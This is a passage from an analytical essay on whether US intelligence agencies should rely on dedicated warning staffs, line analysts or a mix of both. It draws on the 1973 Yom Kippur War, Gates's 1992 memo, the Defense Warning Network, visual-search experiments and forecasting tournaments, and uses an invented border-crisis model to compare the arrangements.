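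Davis described a senior policymaker who was indignant at what he saw as a "bureaucratic imperative to warn to meet weekly deadlines and quotas". This is one unnamed person's complaint, but a staff that must fill a weekly list will have to put something on it even in quiet weeks.

A warning staff need not object every time. Even a dissenter who does may bring a fact the leader had not heard, and that fact can change the leader's estimate of the odds even if the objection itself does not. Betts's point is much stronger against an office required to disagree than against one required to search for threats, which can stay quiet when it finds nothing. Experiments on devil's advocates can show how much leaders discount an assigned critic.

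His argument also applies to this camp's preferred remedies. If an agency requires every analyst to list triggers and signposts, analysts can fill in the list without thinking. Davis reported that alternative analysis, his term for such methods, already had a reputation in some circles as an exercise for its own sake that policymakers largely ignored.

### The 2011 change

The government does not seem to have published its reasons for abolishing the post of National Intelligence Officer for Warning in 2011, so the best available guide to them is the reorganization then under way. James Clapper became Director of National Intelligence, the head of the US intelligence agencies, in August 2010 and promptly created National Intelligence Managers for every region and subject. Each manager was to be accountable for everything the agencies did on a topic, including collection, analysis, budgets,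 staff and training. Earlier directors had appointed such managers for only a few hard cases, including Iran and North Korea.

Kojm (2015), in *Change and Continuity*, explains the purpose as "unity of effort", a phrase from the commission that investigated the September 11 attacks. Kojm chaired the National Intelligence Council from 2009 to 2014, so the abolition fell within his term, but his article does not mention the warning post. Any link between the two changes is therefore an inference, though a fairly natural one. If one manager answers for all the work on a region, warning about that region would seem to be part of the job, and an officer who warns about every region overlaps with every manager. Clapper's system divided accountability by region, whereas the 1992 task force had wanted one person accountable for warning worldwide.

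Kojm thought the reform worked well. The managers took over administrative tasks, which left the council's officers more time for analysis. Between 2010 and 2014 the council tripled its analysis for senior policy meetings and doubled its total output, with 6 percent fewer staff. It also had its officers criticize one another's drafts. The officer for economics improved articles on Russia and Egypt, for example, and an officer from a medical intelligence centre made sure papers on Africa dealt with HIV. So colleagues from other fields can challenge an expert's work without a warning staff, at least after someone has decided to write the paper.

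That decision is the weak point. By Kojm's account, most of the council's work answered or anticipated policymakers' requests, and it wrote only a few major papers each year on its own initiative. A leader who believes the troops will go home has no reason to ask for a paper on an invasion. Kojm was also assessing a system he had helped run, and he measured it by the number of papers. His figures don't show whether the council warned more often or more accurately after the warning officer had gone.

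### Training, time and rewards

Even supporters agree that telling every analyst to warn is not enough. Davis asked for better doctrine, more staff for in-depth work, career incentives, steady attention from senior leaders and, above all, training.

He gave an example of what analysts should practise. If they believe that a friendly government is safe because its security forces are loyal, they should ask whether public anger about the economy might matter more than loyalty, and whether junior officers would obey an order to put down a protest. They should consider what could set off a crisis, such as a corruption scandal or a breakdown in food distribution, and then decide what to watch. His suggestions included church sermons and the price of rice. Once a country expert has learned to ask these questions, she can do this better than someone who does not know the country.

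The analyst also needs time. According to Davis, the CIA kept a rough balance between immediate and longer-range work at least through the 1980s. Staff cuts in the 1990s seemed to fall much more heavily on strategic warning and other in-depth analysis, and after September 2001 the agencies moved still more analysts to immediate threats. *The State of Strategic Intelligence*, an article published by the CIA, contends that the people who designed the American system in 1947 would be surprised, perhaps incensed, by the later neglect of long-range work.

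Protecting analysts' time for warning need not take more staff time than a separate warning staff would. If an office of ten analysts kept half a day a week free for each of them, it would give up as much working time as if it had lent one full-time analyst to a warning staff. But the office chief can cancel the half-days whenever the week gets busy, and hardly anyone outside the office will notice.

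Rewarding analysts for warning is harder. If an analyst gives warnings of events she considers 10 percent likely, most will look wrong, and her manager has to explain to his own superiors why he is promoting someone who keeps warning of invasions that don't happen. Proctor describes offices that do nearly the opposite. Where publication counts help decide reviews and promotions, analysts have good reason to keep writing current intelligence.

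According to Manosevitz, Gentry and Gordon reply that managers will not support warning by line analysts. Proctor disputes their low opinion of the analysts themselves, but he also doubts that every branch could become a warning branch, because the branches set deadlines and defend the analytic line. He concludes that relying on ordinary production for warning would risk repeating past failures.

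A writer who disagrees with Gentry and Gordon about talent thus supports their view of managers. Davis also gives them some support, since he admitted the "age-old danger" that daily work would drive out deeper analysis through managers' orders or career incentives. None of them offers figures on how much time line analysts get for warning, or on what happens to the careers of those who use it. The inspector general's complaint about speed and brevity is the closest thing to an independent finding, and it supports the critics.

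Still, the same managers would have to staff and fund a separate office, and defend it when budgets fell. An office chief who won't spare his best analyst for half a day a week is unlikely to lend her to a warning staff for two years.

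## The case for combining the two

Under a mixed arrangement, an office's best analyst stays in her job and usually writes the warnings herself, so her chief doesn't have to lend her to a warning staff for two years. A small staff elsewhere in the agency brings questions and older reports to her. If her branch would rather not send a warning, the staff can take it to the leader.

Supporters think a dedicated warning staff and the wider body of analysts can each make up for a weakness in the other. Weinbaum, Parachini and colleagues (2018), in *Perspectives and Opportunities in Intelligence for U.S. Leaders*, summarize the usual complaints about relying on only one of them. Warning comes to depend on one person's personality when a single official is responsible for it, and other offices may neglect it. If all analysts are responsible, nobody is accountable for a failure. A mixed arrangement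 makes somebody accountable for getting warnings written but leaves most of the writing to people who know the subject.

Whether this works depends on how the warnings are combined. Suppose 100 border crises like the invented one lead to 10 invasions. The line analysts warn before 6 of them and raise 9 false alarms. A warning staff, working alone, would warn before half of all invasions and in a fifth of the crises that don't lead to invasion. If its mistakes are unrelated to the line analysts', it will catch 2 of the 4 invasions they missed but add about 16 false alarms. Now suppose someone screens the warnings from both groups and lets through 7 of the 8 correct ones and 10 of the 25 false ones. The table shows the total loss if the leader takes precautions after every warning he receives and precautions avert 20 units of damage, as before.

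| Arrangement | Invasions warned of | False alarms | Loss if precautions cost 1 | Loss if precautions cost 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Line analysts alone | 6 | 9 | 95 | 155 |
| Line analysts and staff, no screening | 8 | 25 | 73 | 205 |
| Line analysts and staff, with screening | 7 | 10 | 77 | 145 |

The staff is well worth having when precautions are cheap, although screening then does slightly more harm than good. When precautions are expensive, adding the staff without screening is worse than ignoring every warning, which would cost 200 units, but adding it with screening is better than relying on the line analysts alone. These results assume that the staff sees its own evidence. If it reads only the line analysts' summaries, it may miss the same invasions they do and add only false alarms.

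Weinbaum and colleagues would put less weight on any such comparison. They argue that no organizational structure can remove the difficulty of noticing a slow threat or of warning leaders about something that has rarely happened before. They are surely right about the difficulty, but the invented figures suggest that the choice of arrangement can still change the number and kind of mistakes.

### Gates's design of July 1992

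Robert Gates, the Director of Central Intelligence, described a mixed arrangement step by step in *Warning*, his memorandum of 17 July 1992 to the heads of the intelligence agencies. He was responding to a task force he had appointed, and he began by defining warning narrowly. To warn, he wrote, is to "sound an alarm", which implies that leaders may have to act and is different from merely informing them. His definition covered events that could involve American forces, from embassy evacuations upwards, and sudden setbacks to American foreign policy or security, such as coups, wars between other countries and surges of refugees. It excluded anything more than six months away.

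A small staff can't watch everything, so some limit makes sense, but Gates's six-month limit excluded what Gentry and Gordon call strategic warning, which starts at six months. His definition would easily have covered the four divisions on the border, with an invasion possible within three months. Weinbaum and colleagues note that it also leaves out gradual developments with long-term consequences. They list China's construction in the South China Sea among the events since 2014 that have raised doubts about American warning, and it is hard to imagine that construction prompting a sudden alarm in any particular month.

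Gates also told each major agency to set up or designate a focal point, a warning element with duties much like those the task force had proposed. The focal points stayed under their agencies' control but took general guidance from the National Intelligence Officer for Warning. Gates moved the existing national warning staff into that officer's office and wanted its members to have complementary specialities.

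In the invented case, Gates's procedure would go roughly as follows. The focal point in one agency links the four divisions to the cancelled summer training and the missing freight wagons. It drafts a warning report and issues it through the national warning officer, who may also start reports himself. The report goes to the Director and the other agency heads, and Gates suggested that it reach them within one or two hours of completion. Each agency must then send the officer a written reaction by a deadline he sets according to the urgency. Meanwhile, a senior official tells him what the collectors are doing about the border. The officer summarizes the replies for the Director and attaches the originals.

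The Director, or his deputy if he is away, decides whether policymakers should get the report. The Director also decides whether to order a National Intelligence Estimate on this single danger. The warning officer would produce the estimate with the regional officers and the agencies' analysts. If the Director takes either step, he also directs the collectors to work harder on the subject, and the warning officer monitors what they do. After an estimate, the warning officer can issue short updates with the Director's approval.

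Gates wanted to limit false alarms and make warnings hard to dismiss. The written reactions and the Director's decision guard against false alarms. If the report relies on the requisitioned trucks, the country analyst can explain the harvest in her agency's reaction, which lowers the estimate from 40 percent to about 12 percent. The Director can then hold the report back if precautions are expensive, or release it with the lower figure if they are cheap.

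Gates's procedure answers the objection that Patton's specialists had to know what to ask the regional experts. An expert can volunteer the fact about the harvest because she has seen the claim it undermines. The agency heads might not consult her, so the Director of Central Intelligence added that he should hear the views of the line analysts as well as the warning officer's.

Direct delivery and compulsory replies make a warning harder to dismiss. A branch chief can ignore a telephone call from a warning analyst, but he takes a greater risk if he ignores the head of his own agency, who has the report and must answer it in writing by noon. If the answer is only that the troops have always gone home before, the Director can ask about the freight wagons. Unlike in ordinary coordination, the agencies could object to a report but could not rewrite it. An estimate would bring back the usual coordination,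 but by then the Director would have seen the original warning.

The design still had weak points. A line analyst could not start a report herself and had to persuade a focal point or the warning officer to do it. The Director could stop any report, so his preconceptions mattered a great deal. Gates hoped to keep policymakers from brushing warnings aside, but only the agencies had to reply in writing, so a president could still ignore a report.

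Every six months, a vice chairman of the National Intelligence Council was to review the system's output and report on its performance. These reviews might have supplied the record of hits and false alarms that neither side in the dispute has. But such a record would need probabilities attached to the warnings, and Gates didn't ask the officer to include them.

Gates refused the task force's request to make the warning officer a vice chairman of the council. He was "not persuaded" that this was necessary, promised to give the officer enough authority without it, and noted that he could change the post's status later. The officer could still add a personal assessment to the agencies' joint one, as the task force had wanted, but he would be contradicting regional officers of his own rank and agencies whose heads outranked him. The procedure also depended on the warning officer's post, which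 the government abolished in 2011.

### The Defense Warning Network

The Defense Department kept its own mixed arrangement. Its directive *The Defense Warning Network* (2013), which Ashton Carter signed as deputy secretary, sets out the rules. The latest revision, in August 2020, only updated an official's title. *DoW Directives*, the official list from the renamed Department of War, still showed that version in August 2026.

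Most of the knowledge comes from line organizations. The Defense Intelligence Agency provides regional and technical experts, and the regional military commands watch the long-standing dangers that the agency's director or the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff assigns them. The intelligence directorate of the Joint Staff, which serves the Chairman, manages the network day to day. It covers problems that need more than one part of defence intelligence, evaluates each part's warning work, and maintains a warning executive staff that manages the mission and does some analysis.

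The network's remit is far wider than the one Gates chose. The Department of Defense wants warning over "broad time horizons", including notice of developments that could challenge American military superiority beyond the end of its multi-year spending plan. This avoids the gap that Gates left beyond six months. The department wants to hear about opportunities as well as threats, and its list of subjects includes energy and the environment. The wider remit gives the executive staff much more to watch, and a staff with too many subjects can become overworked, like the offices it exists to help.

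A Defense Warning Council brings together the department's intelligence chiefs and senior commanders. The department's head of policy can advise the council but not vote, and the CIA takes part only when the council wants its advice. So the council can speak for defence intelligence, but it is a poor substitute for a national warning office.

The rules could both help and hinder dissent. The department expects the network's collaborative character to help minority opinions, which it admits standard analysis often discounts. Yet it makes the council the main forum for "reaching consensus" on matters such as issuing a warning, and Grabo thought the search for consensus weakened warnings. Neither the council nor the Joint Staff has a duty resembling Gates's requirement for written reactions by a deadline. An analyst who disagreed with the majority would probably need the executive staff to take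 up her case. The directive doesn't show how often that happens, because it lists duties and contains no record of performance.

The network's Watch Conditions, which Proctor describes, are a useful way to report a growing threat that analysts still call "unlikely". The scale runs from 4, when conditions exist for a crisis, to 1, when a crisis is imminent. The arrival of four divisions might move the border from 4 to 3, a potential crisis. The leader would then learn that something has changed, even if the country analyst still expects no invasion. Proctor warns that leaders may think nobody is watching between alerts if analysts speak up only when a threat crosses a threshold, but may stop listening if analysts report every small shift.

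### What Proctor's study can show

Proctor discloses that he was the network's senior analyst before he wrote his 2024 study. He used grounded theory, in which a researcher labels the ideas in documents and conversations, groups the labels, and builds a theory from the groups. The literature on warning gave him 169 labels. Between March and May 2023 he consulted 11 people from the intelligence agencies, many of them in defence warning, and he also used notes from a workshop of about 25 officials. These sources raised the total to 265 labels but hardly changed the groups, so he judged that he had enough material.

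This is a sensible way to find out what insiders mean by warning, but it can't show which arrangement catches more threats, and Proctor doesn't claim that it does. He acknowledges that another researcher could sort the same material differently. He also chose not to treat how often an idea came up as a measure of its importance, so his figures don't measure how many practitioners support each camp. His standard interview questions and workshop prompts didn't directly address which arrangement works best, so his conclusions about organization rest mainly on the earlier literature and his own reasoning about incentives.

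His main conclusion is that any analyst could learn to warn with the right training, but that ordinary branches won't do it reliably. So he wants some people to specialize in warning and help the others do it. He compares them to the agencies' existing specialists in analytic methods. Every analyst has to use sound methods, but the agencies still find it worthwhile to have a few people who know those methods especially well.

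That comparison supports a mixed arrangement, although methods specialists, unlike warning officers, seldom have to tell a president that his policy is failing. Proctor himself is wary of hybrids. He expects disputes over territory and thinks such offices often need an unrealistic degree of "tasking authority, executive access, and receptivity." Gates's design shows the problem, because the warning officer could set deadlines for the agencies' replies but the focal points still worked for their own agencies.

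### A White House office or mission managers

Richard Clarke, a former White House counterterrorism official, and R. P. Eddy proposed to deal with access by putting a national warning office in the Executive Office of the President. In Proctor's account, a small, elite team would work outside the intelligence agencies and look for emerging threats across all the departments. Its mandate would be broad, "even intentionally vague", which is nearly the opposite of Gates's careful definition. A vague mandate makes it harder for anyone to say that a strange new threat is outside the office's remit, but easier for a department to complain that the office is interfering in its work.

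Clarke and Eddy also devised a framework, the Cassandra Coefficient, to help leaders pick out the warnings that deserve attention. It considers the warning, the person who gives it, the decision-makers who receive it and the critics who reject it. A White House office could use the framework to sort the alarms it received, somewhat as Gates used written reactions. Proctor observes that the framework doesn't directly address how to make a warning more convincing.

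He thinks the proposed office would suit the search for new threats and the delivery of warnings to the president. He is less sure how it would follow a known threat for months or manage warning during a crisis. He also expects it to meet most, if not all, of the obstacles that the intelligence agencies' warning offices have met. He doesn't list them, but the border case suggests a few. The office would still need the country analyst to explain the harvest, and she would work for somebody else. A president who was sure that the troops would go home could ignore his own staff as easily as he could ignore the CIA.

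Proctor sees more promise in teams at lower levels that join intelligence officers to the people who would act on a warning. Military targeting is his model, because operations staff own the doctrine even though intelligence analysis is a large part of the work. In such teams, he suggests, warning specialists could serve as mission managers. They would understand the whole warning mission, coordinate the analysts' contributions, and press colleagues to consider unlikely outcomes. Now and then they would have the authority to assign a task. (Clapper's National Intelligence Managers each had a region or subject, whereas these people would manage warning itself.)

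Proctor divides the work they would manage into four functions, and he doesn't think one office has to perform them all. "Exploratory" warning means looking for new threats and deciding which deserve attention. "Transition" warning means tracking a known threat as it becomes more likely, and "dynamic" warning supports quick decisions in a crisis. "Explicit" warning, which continues throughout, means getting the message to someone who can act on it. In the border example, a small team might first notice that the neighbour was vulnerable. The country analyst would then watch the divisions, and a round-the-clock watch centre would take over the detailed reporting if an attack looked imminent. The officer who briefs the leader every morning would deliver the warnings. The mission manager would check that each of them knew their part, and that someone kept tracking the freight wagons when the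 work changed hands.

He or she could also ask a planner how long it would take to get citizens out of the neighbouring country. If it would take three weeks, the leader would need a warning at least that long before the invasion, even if the analysts would prefer to wait. A warning staff that talks only to other analysts may never learn of this deadline.

Mission managers would still need some of the authority that Proctor considers unrealistic for hybrid offices. This authority may be easier to get at a regional command, where one commander runs both the intelligence staff and the planners and can order them to cooperate. At the national level, the manager would need the backing of the head of all the agencies or of the president. Gates had the chance to provide that backing, but he left the focal points under their own agencies and did not raise the warning officer's rank.

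## Do specialists notice threats that line analysts miss?

Unless a warning staff notices threats that the country analysts missed, or notices them sooner, it can only repeat what they have already written. Noticing a threat is also different from persuading anyone of it. If a staff works out that the chance of an invasion is 40 percent and the leader ignores it, the staff has still detected the threat, and the failure came later. Accounts of famous surprises often confuse detection with persuasion, so it helps to ask who knew what in each case, and when.

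### October 1973

Egypt and Syria attacked Israel on 6 October 1973 to recover land they had lost in the 1967 war. The Watch Committee, part of the American warning system, had a permanent staff, but on the afternoon of 4 October it reported that it did not expect war. An official history quoted in Jewish Virtual Library's *NSA Review Of Intelligence Failures In The Yom Kippur War* describes this conclusion as haunting the agencies "like no other since Pearl Harbor".

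The committee met again at nine on the morning of the 6th, after the war had started. The Watch Committee (1973) still found "no hard evidence" of a major coordinated offensive, and thought the two sides had probably frightened each other into a clash. It knew that the Soviet Union, which armed both Arab states, had hastily withdrawn some of its people, probably families. A warning specialist ought to consider that a government evacuating families in a hurry may know its friends are about to attack. The committee decided instead that the growing tension had alarmed the Soviets, and that their departure had then increased the tension.

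In December a staff serving the Director of Central Intelligence finished a post-mortem. The staff had read everything relevant that the agencies had published since May, including the Watch Committee's reports, and reviewed thousands of raw reports. Shryock (1977), in *The Intelligence Community Post-Mortem Program, 1973-1975*, writes that they found no official statement resembling a warning from any office that produced finished intelligence. They presumably meant the period just before the war, because they praised a State Department memorandum from May. Shryock bore much of the responsibility for the post-mortems and wrote about them partly from memory.

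The agencies had plenty of evidence. The CIA's *President Nixon and the Role of Intelligence in the 1973 Arab-Israeli War* (2013) describes a report of 29 September that set out a Syrian plan to attack along an 80-kilometre front with at least four divisions, whose brigade commanders already had their orders. New Hampshire Public Radio (2013) reported that analysts disregarded such evidence because they considered war too implausible. The CIA's historian, however, found that they had noticed the preparations, debated the reports and written about them, but thought that the troops were exercising, as in earlier years, and that President Sadat of Egypt was bluffing, as he had before.

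Their explanation rested on the argument that Sadat and President Assad of Syria would not attack Israel, because both were rational and any rational leader could see that an attack would end in disaster. Confidence in Israel's strength was high, and in July the CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency had jointly asserted that the Egyptian army could not cross the Suez Canal in force.

Some American officials did expect a war, but they were not on the warning staff. On 31 May the State Department's intelligence bureau had called war by autumn a "better than even bet". National Security Archive (2013), a group that publishes declassified documents, identifies the author as Roger Merrick, the bureau's desk officer for Egypt, who had help from two colleagues. Merrick was a line analyst who thought Sadat had run out of diplomatic options and would start a war, even if he could not win it, to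 make the great powers intervene. Tracking military movements could not have produced this judgment about Egyptian politics.

National Security Archive's *The Secrecy Court of Last Resort* (2009) quotes Merrick's estimate that war would become more likely than not if a United Nations debate the following week produced no convincing movement. A National Intelligence Estimate that May took a similar view. It suggested that if diplomacy disappointed Sadat again, the temptation to use force despite the military consequences "might prove irresistible".

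Shryock and Merrick gave conflicting accounts of the next four months. Shryock thought the biggest mystery of the affair was that analysts had totally forgotten the wisdom of Merrick's memorandum. Merrick recalled that his bureau and the State Department's Near East office argued about the memorandum until the war began. Both may be right, if the argument stayed inside the department.

Keeley (2023), in *NSA Was Right*, argues that the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, had concluded by September that Egypt would attack in early October. Its linguists and technicians worked on the intercepts every day and noticed that the Egyptians had tightened the security of their communications. The CIA's analysts, who had to cope with about 200 NSA reports a week, took the intercepts as more evidence of an exercise. Two days before the attack, NSA took the unusual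 step of sending a young briefer to the CIA, but she did not convince the analysts. In Britain, Colonel John Davies, who managed analysts of the Middle East, drew the right conclusion from similar intercepts in early October, but his colleagues ignored him.

The NSA staff specialized in one type of source, and warning was not their job. A government directive limited their agency to reporting what it intercepted. Keeley may overstate how certain NSA was, because he relies heavily on its own histories and nearly all its prewar reports remain secret. The post-mortem described the evidence as ominous and often accurate, but not conclusive.

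It's unclear from this case whether long experience makes analysts more likely to miss a threat. Shryock thought earlier false alarms had made the analysts less responsive to new warnings, which fits the woman in the border example, who has twice seen the troops go home. But the CIA's historian adds that several of the agency's most knowledgeable Middle East analysts and managers had just left for other work, and that people newer to the region had replaced them. Newcomers can also come to expect a false alarm, since they can learn about the earlier ones from the files within a week.

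The Watch Committee's record in 1973 weakens the case for a warning staff, though it tests only one design. The agencies had to agree on the committee's conclusions, so if every agency expected peace, the committee probably would too. Gentry and Gordon's exempt unit would not have needed the agencies' agreement, but its members would have read the same files and might have believed the same argument.

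Shryock's account of other post-mortems suggests that agencies can notice a threat and then neglect it. About eighteen months before India exploded a nuclear device in May 1974, an estimate concluded that it could do so at almost any time. After the estimate came out, reports on the subject nearly stopped, and in the last months before the test the agencies' publications ignored the possibility.

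Something similar happened with Cyprus. In late 1973, analysts foresaw trouble because the new Greek strongman, Ionides, wanted to unite the island with Greece. But by early July 1974 they suggested that policymakers need not worry about an immediate crisis, partly because an untested source had said that Ionides would not act soon. He backed a coup in Cyprus in mid-July, and Turkey invaded within the week.

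In three cases, somebody saw the danger months ahead, but the agencies then stopped pursuing it. Grabo wanted a warning staff to prevent this by keeping old reports and rereading them. But a warning staff existed throughout all three cases. It may have considered an Indian nuclear test outside its job, but it can hardly have thought the same about an attack on Israel.

### One case in each box

In October 1990, a US intelligence estimate predicted that the Yugoslav federation would cease to function within a year and would probably dissolve within two. Policymakers ignored it. Slovenia and Croatia declared independence the following June. The United States had a National Intelligence Officer for Warning at the time, but he probably deserves little of the credit for the forecast, because the National Intelligence Council's regional officers normally run such estimates, and analysts from the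 agencies draft and review them.

Russian troops seized Crimea from Ukraine in February and March 2014, less than three years after the US government abolished the warning officer's post. Members of Congress complained that the intelligence agencies had failed to predict it. A spokesman for the Director of National Intelligence rejected the charge, saying the agencies had told policymakers that Russian military action there was possible. Both could be right, because "possible", like "unlikely", covers a wide range of probabilities. Without the reports themselves, Crimea is best classed as a probable miss.

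American intelligence did much better before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine on 24 February 2022, though it still had no national warning officer. By the autumn of 2021 the agencies had concluded that Russia was planning a major attack. In early November President Biden sent the CIA director, William Burns, to Moscow to warn against it, and other officials briefed American allies. Public accounts generally credit the agencies together and stress how much secret information the agencies had about Russian plans. They don't make clear which office reached the judgment first.

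The French services watched the same build-up and got it wrong. General Thierry Burkhard, the head of France's armed forces, told *Le Monde* in March 2022 that they had thought Russia would lose far too much by conquering Ukraine and had other options. Their reasoning was nearly the same as the argument about Sadat. The Americans may have avoided this mistake because they had better information, regardless of how well they were organized.

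| | Warning given | Warning missed |
|---|---|---|
| **National warning office in place** | Yugoslavia 1990, probably by regional officers and line analysts | October 1973, by the Watch Committee and most line analysts |
| **No national warning office** | Ukraine 2021–22, by the agencies together | Crimea 2014, by the agencies together (disputed) |

The table supports neither side, since it shows one success and one failure with a national warning office, and one of each without. The rows are also less different than they look. The Defense Department had its own warning network in both 2014 and 2022, so the cases in the bottom row lacked only a national office. In the top row, people outside the warning office probably deserve the credit for the success.

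Adding more famous cases would not help much, because failures are more likely to become famous than successes. Suppose a service warns of 80 out of 100 real threats. If historians study all 20 misses but only 4 of the successes, they will find a warning in only 4 of 24 cases, and a good service will look very poor. Official inquiries can be just as skewed toward failures. Shryock's division produced seven post-mortems, mostly about disappointments, and one paper on a success, and nobody ever asked it for another paper on a success. Manosevitz lists Gentry and Gordon's four historical cases as the German invasion of the Soviet Union in 1941, the Normandy landings of 1944, October 1973 and Yugoslavia. In three of them a state misjudged the threat or rejected warnings, and in the fourth leaders ignored a correct warning.

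Some successful warnings also remove the evidence that they were right. If an analyst warns of an invasion and the leader reinforces the threatened neighbour in time, the attacker may give up, and the warning will then be recorded as a false alarm.

Counting the failures under each arrangement is not enough either. Davis lists five major surprises: Pearl Harbor, Korea in 1950, Czechoslovakia in 1968, Iran in 1979 and Kuwait in 1990. The last three came while the United States had a central warning body, but it had one for most of those decades, so the timing is little evidence against such bodies. Kuwait is on the list even though the warning officer did warn, because Davis was judging the system as a whole.

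Offices with the same name can also differ greatly in quality. One warning staff may have experienced people and access to every intercept, while another gets only summaries and whichever staff other offices can spare. Other conditions change between cases too. By 2021 the agencies had already seen Russia take Crimea, which probably made another invasion easier to believe in. An analyst comparing 2014 with 2022 would have to separate the effect of that lesson from the effects of better sources and new managers, and two cases are far too few for that.

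### Looking for something that is hardly ever there

In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had volunteers search for tools in cluttered pictures resembling luggage X-rays, and varied how often a tool appeared. People missed 7 percent of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, 16 percent when one in ten did, and 30 percent when only one in a hundred did. They also gave up looking sooner as tools became rarer.

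This resembles the line analyst who has seen the troops go home and no longer looks very hard. Later experiments, reported in *Low Target Prevalence Is a Stubborn Source of Errors in Visual Search Tasks* (Wolfe, Horowitz and colleagues, 2007), suggest a slightly different explanation. People could still tell pictures with a target from pictures without one about as well as before, but they wanted more evidence before answering yes. As a result, they missed more targets and raised fewer false alarms.

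Some rise in the threshold makes sense. In the border example, precautions pay whenever the chance of invasion is above 5 percent, or odds of 1 to 19. If the chance starts at 1 percent, or odds of 1 to 99, new evidence has to multiply the odds by at least

99 / 19 ≈ 5.2

before the leader should act. An analyst who wants to be right more often than wrong will wait until an invasion is more likely than not, which takes evidence that multiplies the odds by 99. Evidence worth a factor of 20 should make the leader prepare, but this analyst will still write "unlikely" and leave it there. The warning mindset, which Proctor thinks few analysts can switch on at will, may amount largely to using the 5.2 in place of the 99. An analyst can do that without seeing anything in the evidence that her colleagues have missed.

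Wolfe and his colleagues tried several ways to get people to use a better threshold, and most failed. This is discouraging for anyone who hopes to turn line analysts into warners by telling them to be more alert. The researchers did succeed with short bursts of practice in which targets were common and people learned at once whether each answer was right. People then kept the better threshold during long stretches in which targets were rare.

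The results also raise doubts about warning staffs, because an airport screener is already a specialist who looks for threats all day and hardly ever sees one. Radiologists who screen for breast cancer are trained and have a single clear task, but they too miss more when cancer is rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, slipped test cases into these radiologists' ordinary work, and the radiologists missed 30 percent of the cancers. When experts read the same cases in a batch where half showed cancer, they missed 12 percent.

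The size of the effect depends on the task. In *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, Fleck and Mitroff (2007) found that people made many of the misses by responding too quickly, and that the effect largely vanished when they could correct their last answer. Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe (2009) also allowed corrections but used more realistic luggage images, and many of the misses remained. An analyst has days to correct herself, so hasty errors matter less in her job, but repeated checking would not correct overconfidence about what the troops are doing.

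The experiments differ from intelligence work in other ways. A searcher looks at a still picture for a few seconds and knows what a tool looks like. An analyst watches a situation develop over months, argues about it with colleagues, and may not recognize preparations for a kind of attack she has never seen. She might also adjust her judgment as evidence accumulates, which a searcher can't do with a single picture. The experiments give good reason to expect people to under-report rare events, but the figures of 7 and 30 percent shouldn't be applied to invasions.

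A staff that covers many countries may have an advantage. Suppose a typical border has one serious crisis every five years and one crisis in ten ends in invasion. A country analyst will then see an invasion about once in 50 years, which is longer than her career, while a staff that covers 50 such borders will see about one a year. The same proportion of crises ends in invasion for both, so the staff will be tempted to set its threshold for warning just as high. But its members will far more often see what precedes an invasion and learn whether they judged it correctly. The country analyst could get some of this practice from exercises built on old cases.

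### What an hour of training does

If a short course made ordinary analysts much better at estimating probabilities, an agency would have less need for specialists. The best evidence comes from forecasting tournaments that the American intelligence agencies sponsored between 2011 and 2015, in which thousands of volunteers gave probabilities for events such as elections, treaties and military clashes. In *Developing Expert Political Judgment*, Chang, Chen, Mellers and Tetlock (2016) compared volunteers randomly assigned to a course in probabilistic reasoning with volunteers who had no training. The course took less than an hour and taught habits such as starting from how often similar events had happened. Trained forecasters scored 6 to 11 percent better in each of the four years.

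The researchers used the Brier score, which penalizes a forecaster by the square of the distance between the probability and what happened. For a single yes-or-no event, in its simplest form, the score is

(p − outcome)²,

where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, and lower is better. Someone who always gave 55 percent to whatever turned out to be true would score 0.45², or about 0.20. A 10 percent improvement would bring that down to about 0.18, which is what she would get by giving 57 percent. As a return on an hour's work this is impressive, but it doesn't turn a poor forecaster into a good one.

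For rare events, though, a small difference in score can hide a large mistake. Suppose the true chance of invasion is 10 percent. A forecaster who says 10 percent will score 0.090 on average over many such cases. One who says 2 percent will score

0.10 × 0.98² + 0.90 × 0.02² ≈ 0.096.

The better forecaster's score is only about 7 percent lower, but only her leader prepares. An improvement of 6 to 11 percent could therefore matter for warning, if it came from forecasts like these. But the published averages cover many kinds of questions, and nearly all of the trained forecasters' improvement may have come from events with even odds.

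The forecasting tournaments resemble intelligence work more closely than the luggage-picture tests do. Forecasters dealt with real foreign events, often over months, and could revise their answers as news came in. But the organizers wrote the questions, and a warning analyst's hardest task may be to think of the question. Someone asked for the chance that Egypt will attack before November already knows which threat to consider. The volunteers also had no secret sources to keep up with and no published position to defend.

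A related result supports the view that warning takes unusual talent. Each year the organizers put the top 2 percent of forecasters, called superforecasters, into elite teams. Mellers, Stone and colleagues (2015), in *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions*, found that the superforecasters kept their lead in later years, which they would not have done if they had merely been lucky. Most were not professional experts on the countries involved. An agency could therefore choose its warning staff by forecasting scores instead of the list of character traits. However, working in elite teams probably contributed to the superforecasters' lead, and people who do well on several hundred ordinary questions might not do well on one about a surprise attack.

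### Better eyesight or a lower threshold

Present evidence does not show that warning specialists notice threats that line analysts cannot see, and 1973 counts somewhat against the idea. That year, a desk officer and a group of signals experts recognized the danger because they knew Egypt and its communications well, while the warning body did not. The evidence better supports the more modest idea that someone with a different threshold for concern, and time to reread old reports, would take seriously what others had noticed and dismissed. A warning staff could provide both, but so could a line analyst with protected time and regular practice on cases that ended badly.

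An agency could test this by giving both kinds of analyst the files of 100 old border crises, ten of which ended in invasion, with the countries disguised and the number of invasions withheld. Suppose the line analysts catch 5 of the invasions with 9 false alarms, and the warning analysts catch 7 with 20. The difference could easily arise because the warning analysts have a lower threshold for raising an alarm. To check, the agency would ask every analyst for the probability of invasion in each case, then count how many invasions each group would have caught at 9 false alarms. If the warning analysts still caught more, they would be seeing something in the files that the line analysts had missed.

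## Who feels responsible for warning?

An analyst who notices a threat still has to decide that warning of it is her job. Suppose ten analysts, who variously cover railways, trade, the army and the neighbouring countries, have all noticed that freight wagons are missing from civilian lines. Each may assume that a colleague is already writing it up. Treverton's remark about every analyst being a warning analyst was a complaint about this kind of assumption. Defenders of line analysts make the same complaint about a warning staff.

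### Ten analysts, one warning

Diekmann (1985), in *Volunteer's Dilemma*, analysed a game that fits the ten analysts' situation well. If at least one person in a group acts, everyone in it gains b. Each person who acts loses c, which is smaller than b. They all decide at once and can't talk first. Here b is what each analyst would gain if the leader heard about the wagons, and c includes the evening spent writing, the argument with a branch chief and the risk of looking foolish.

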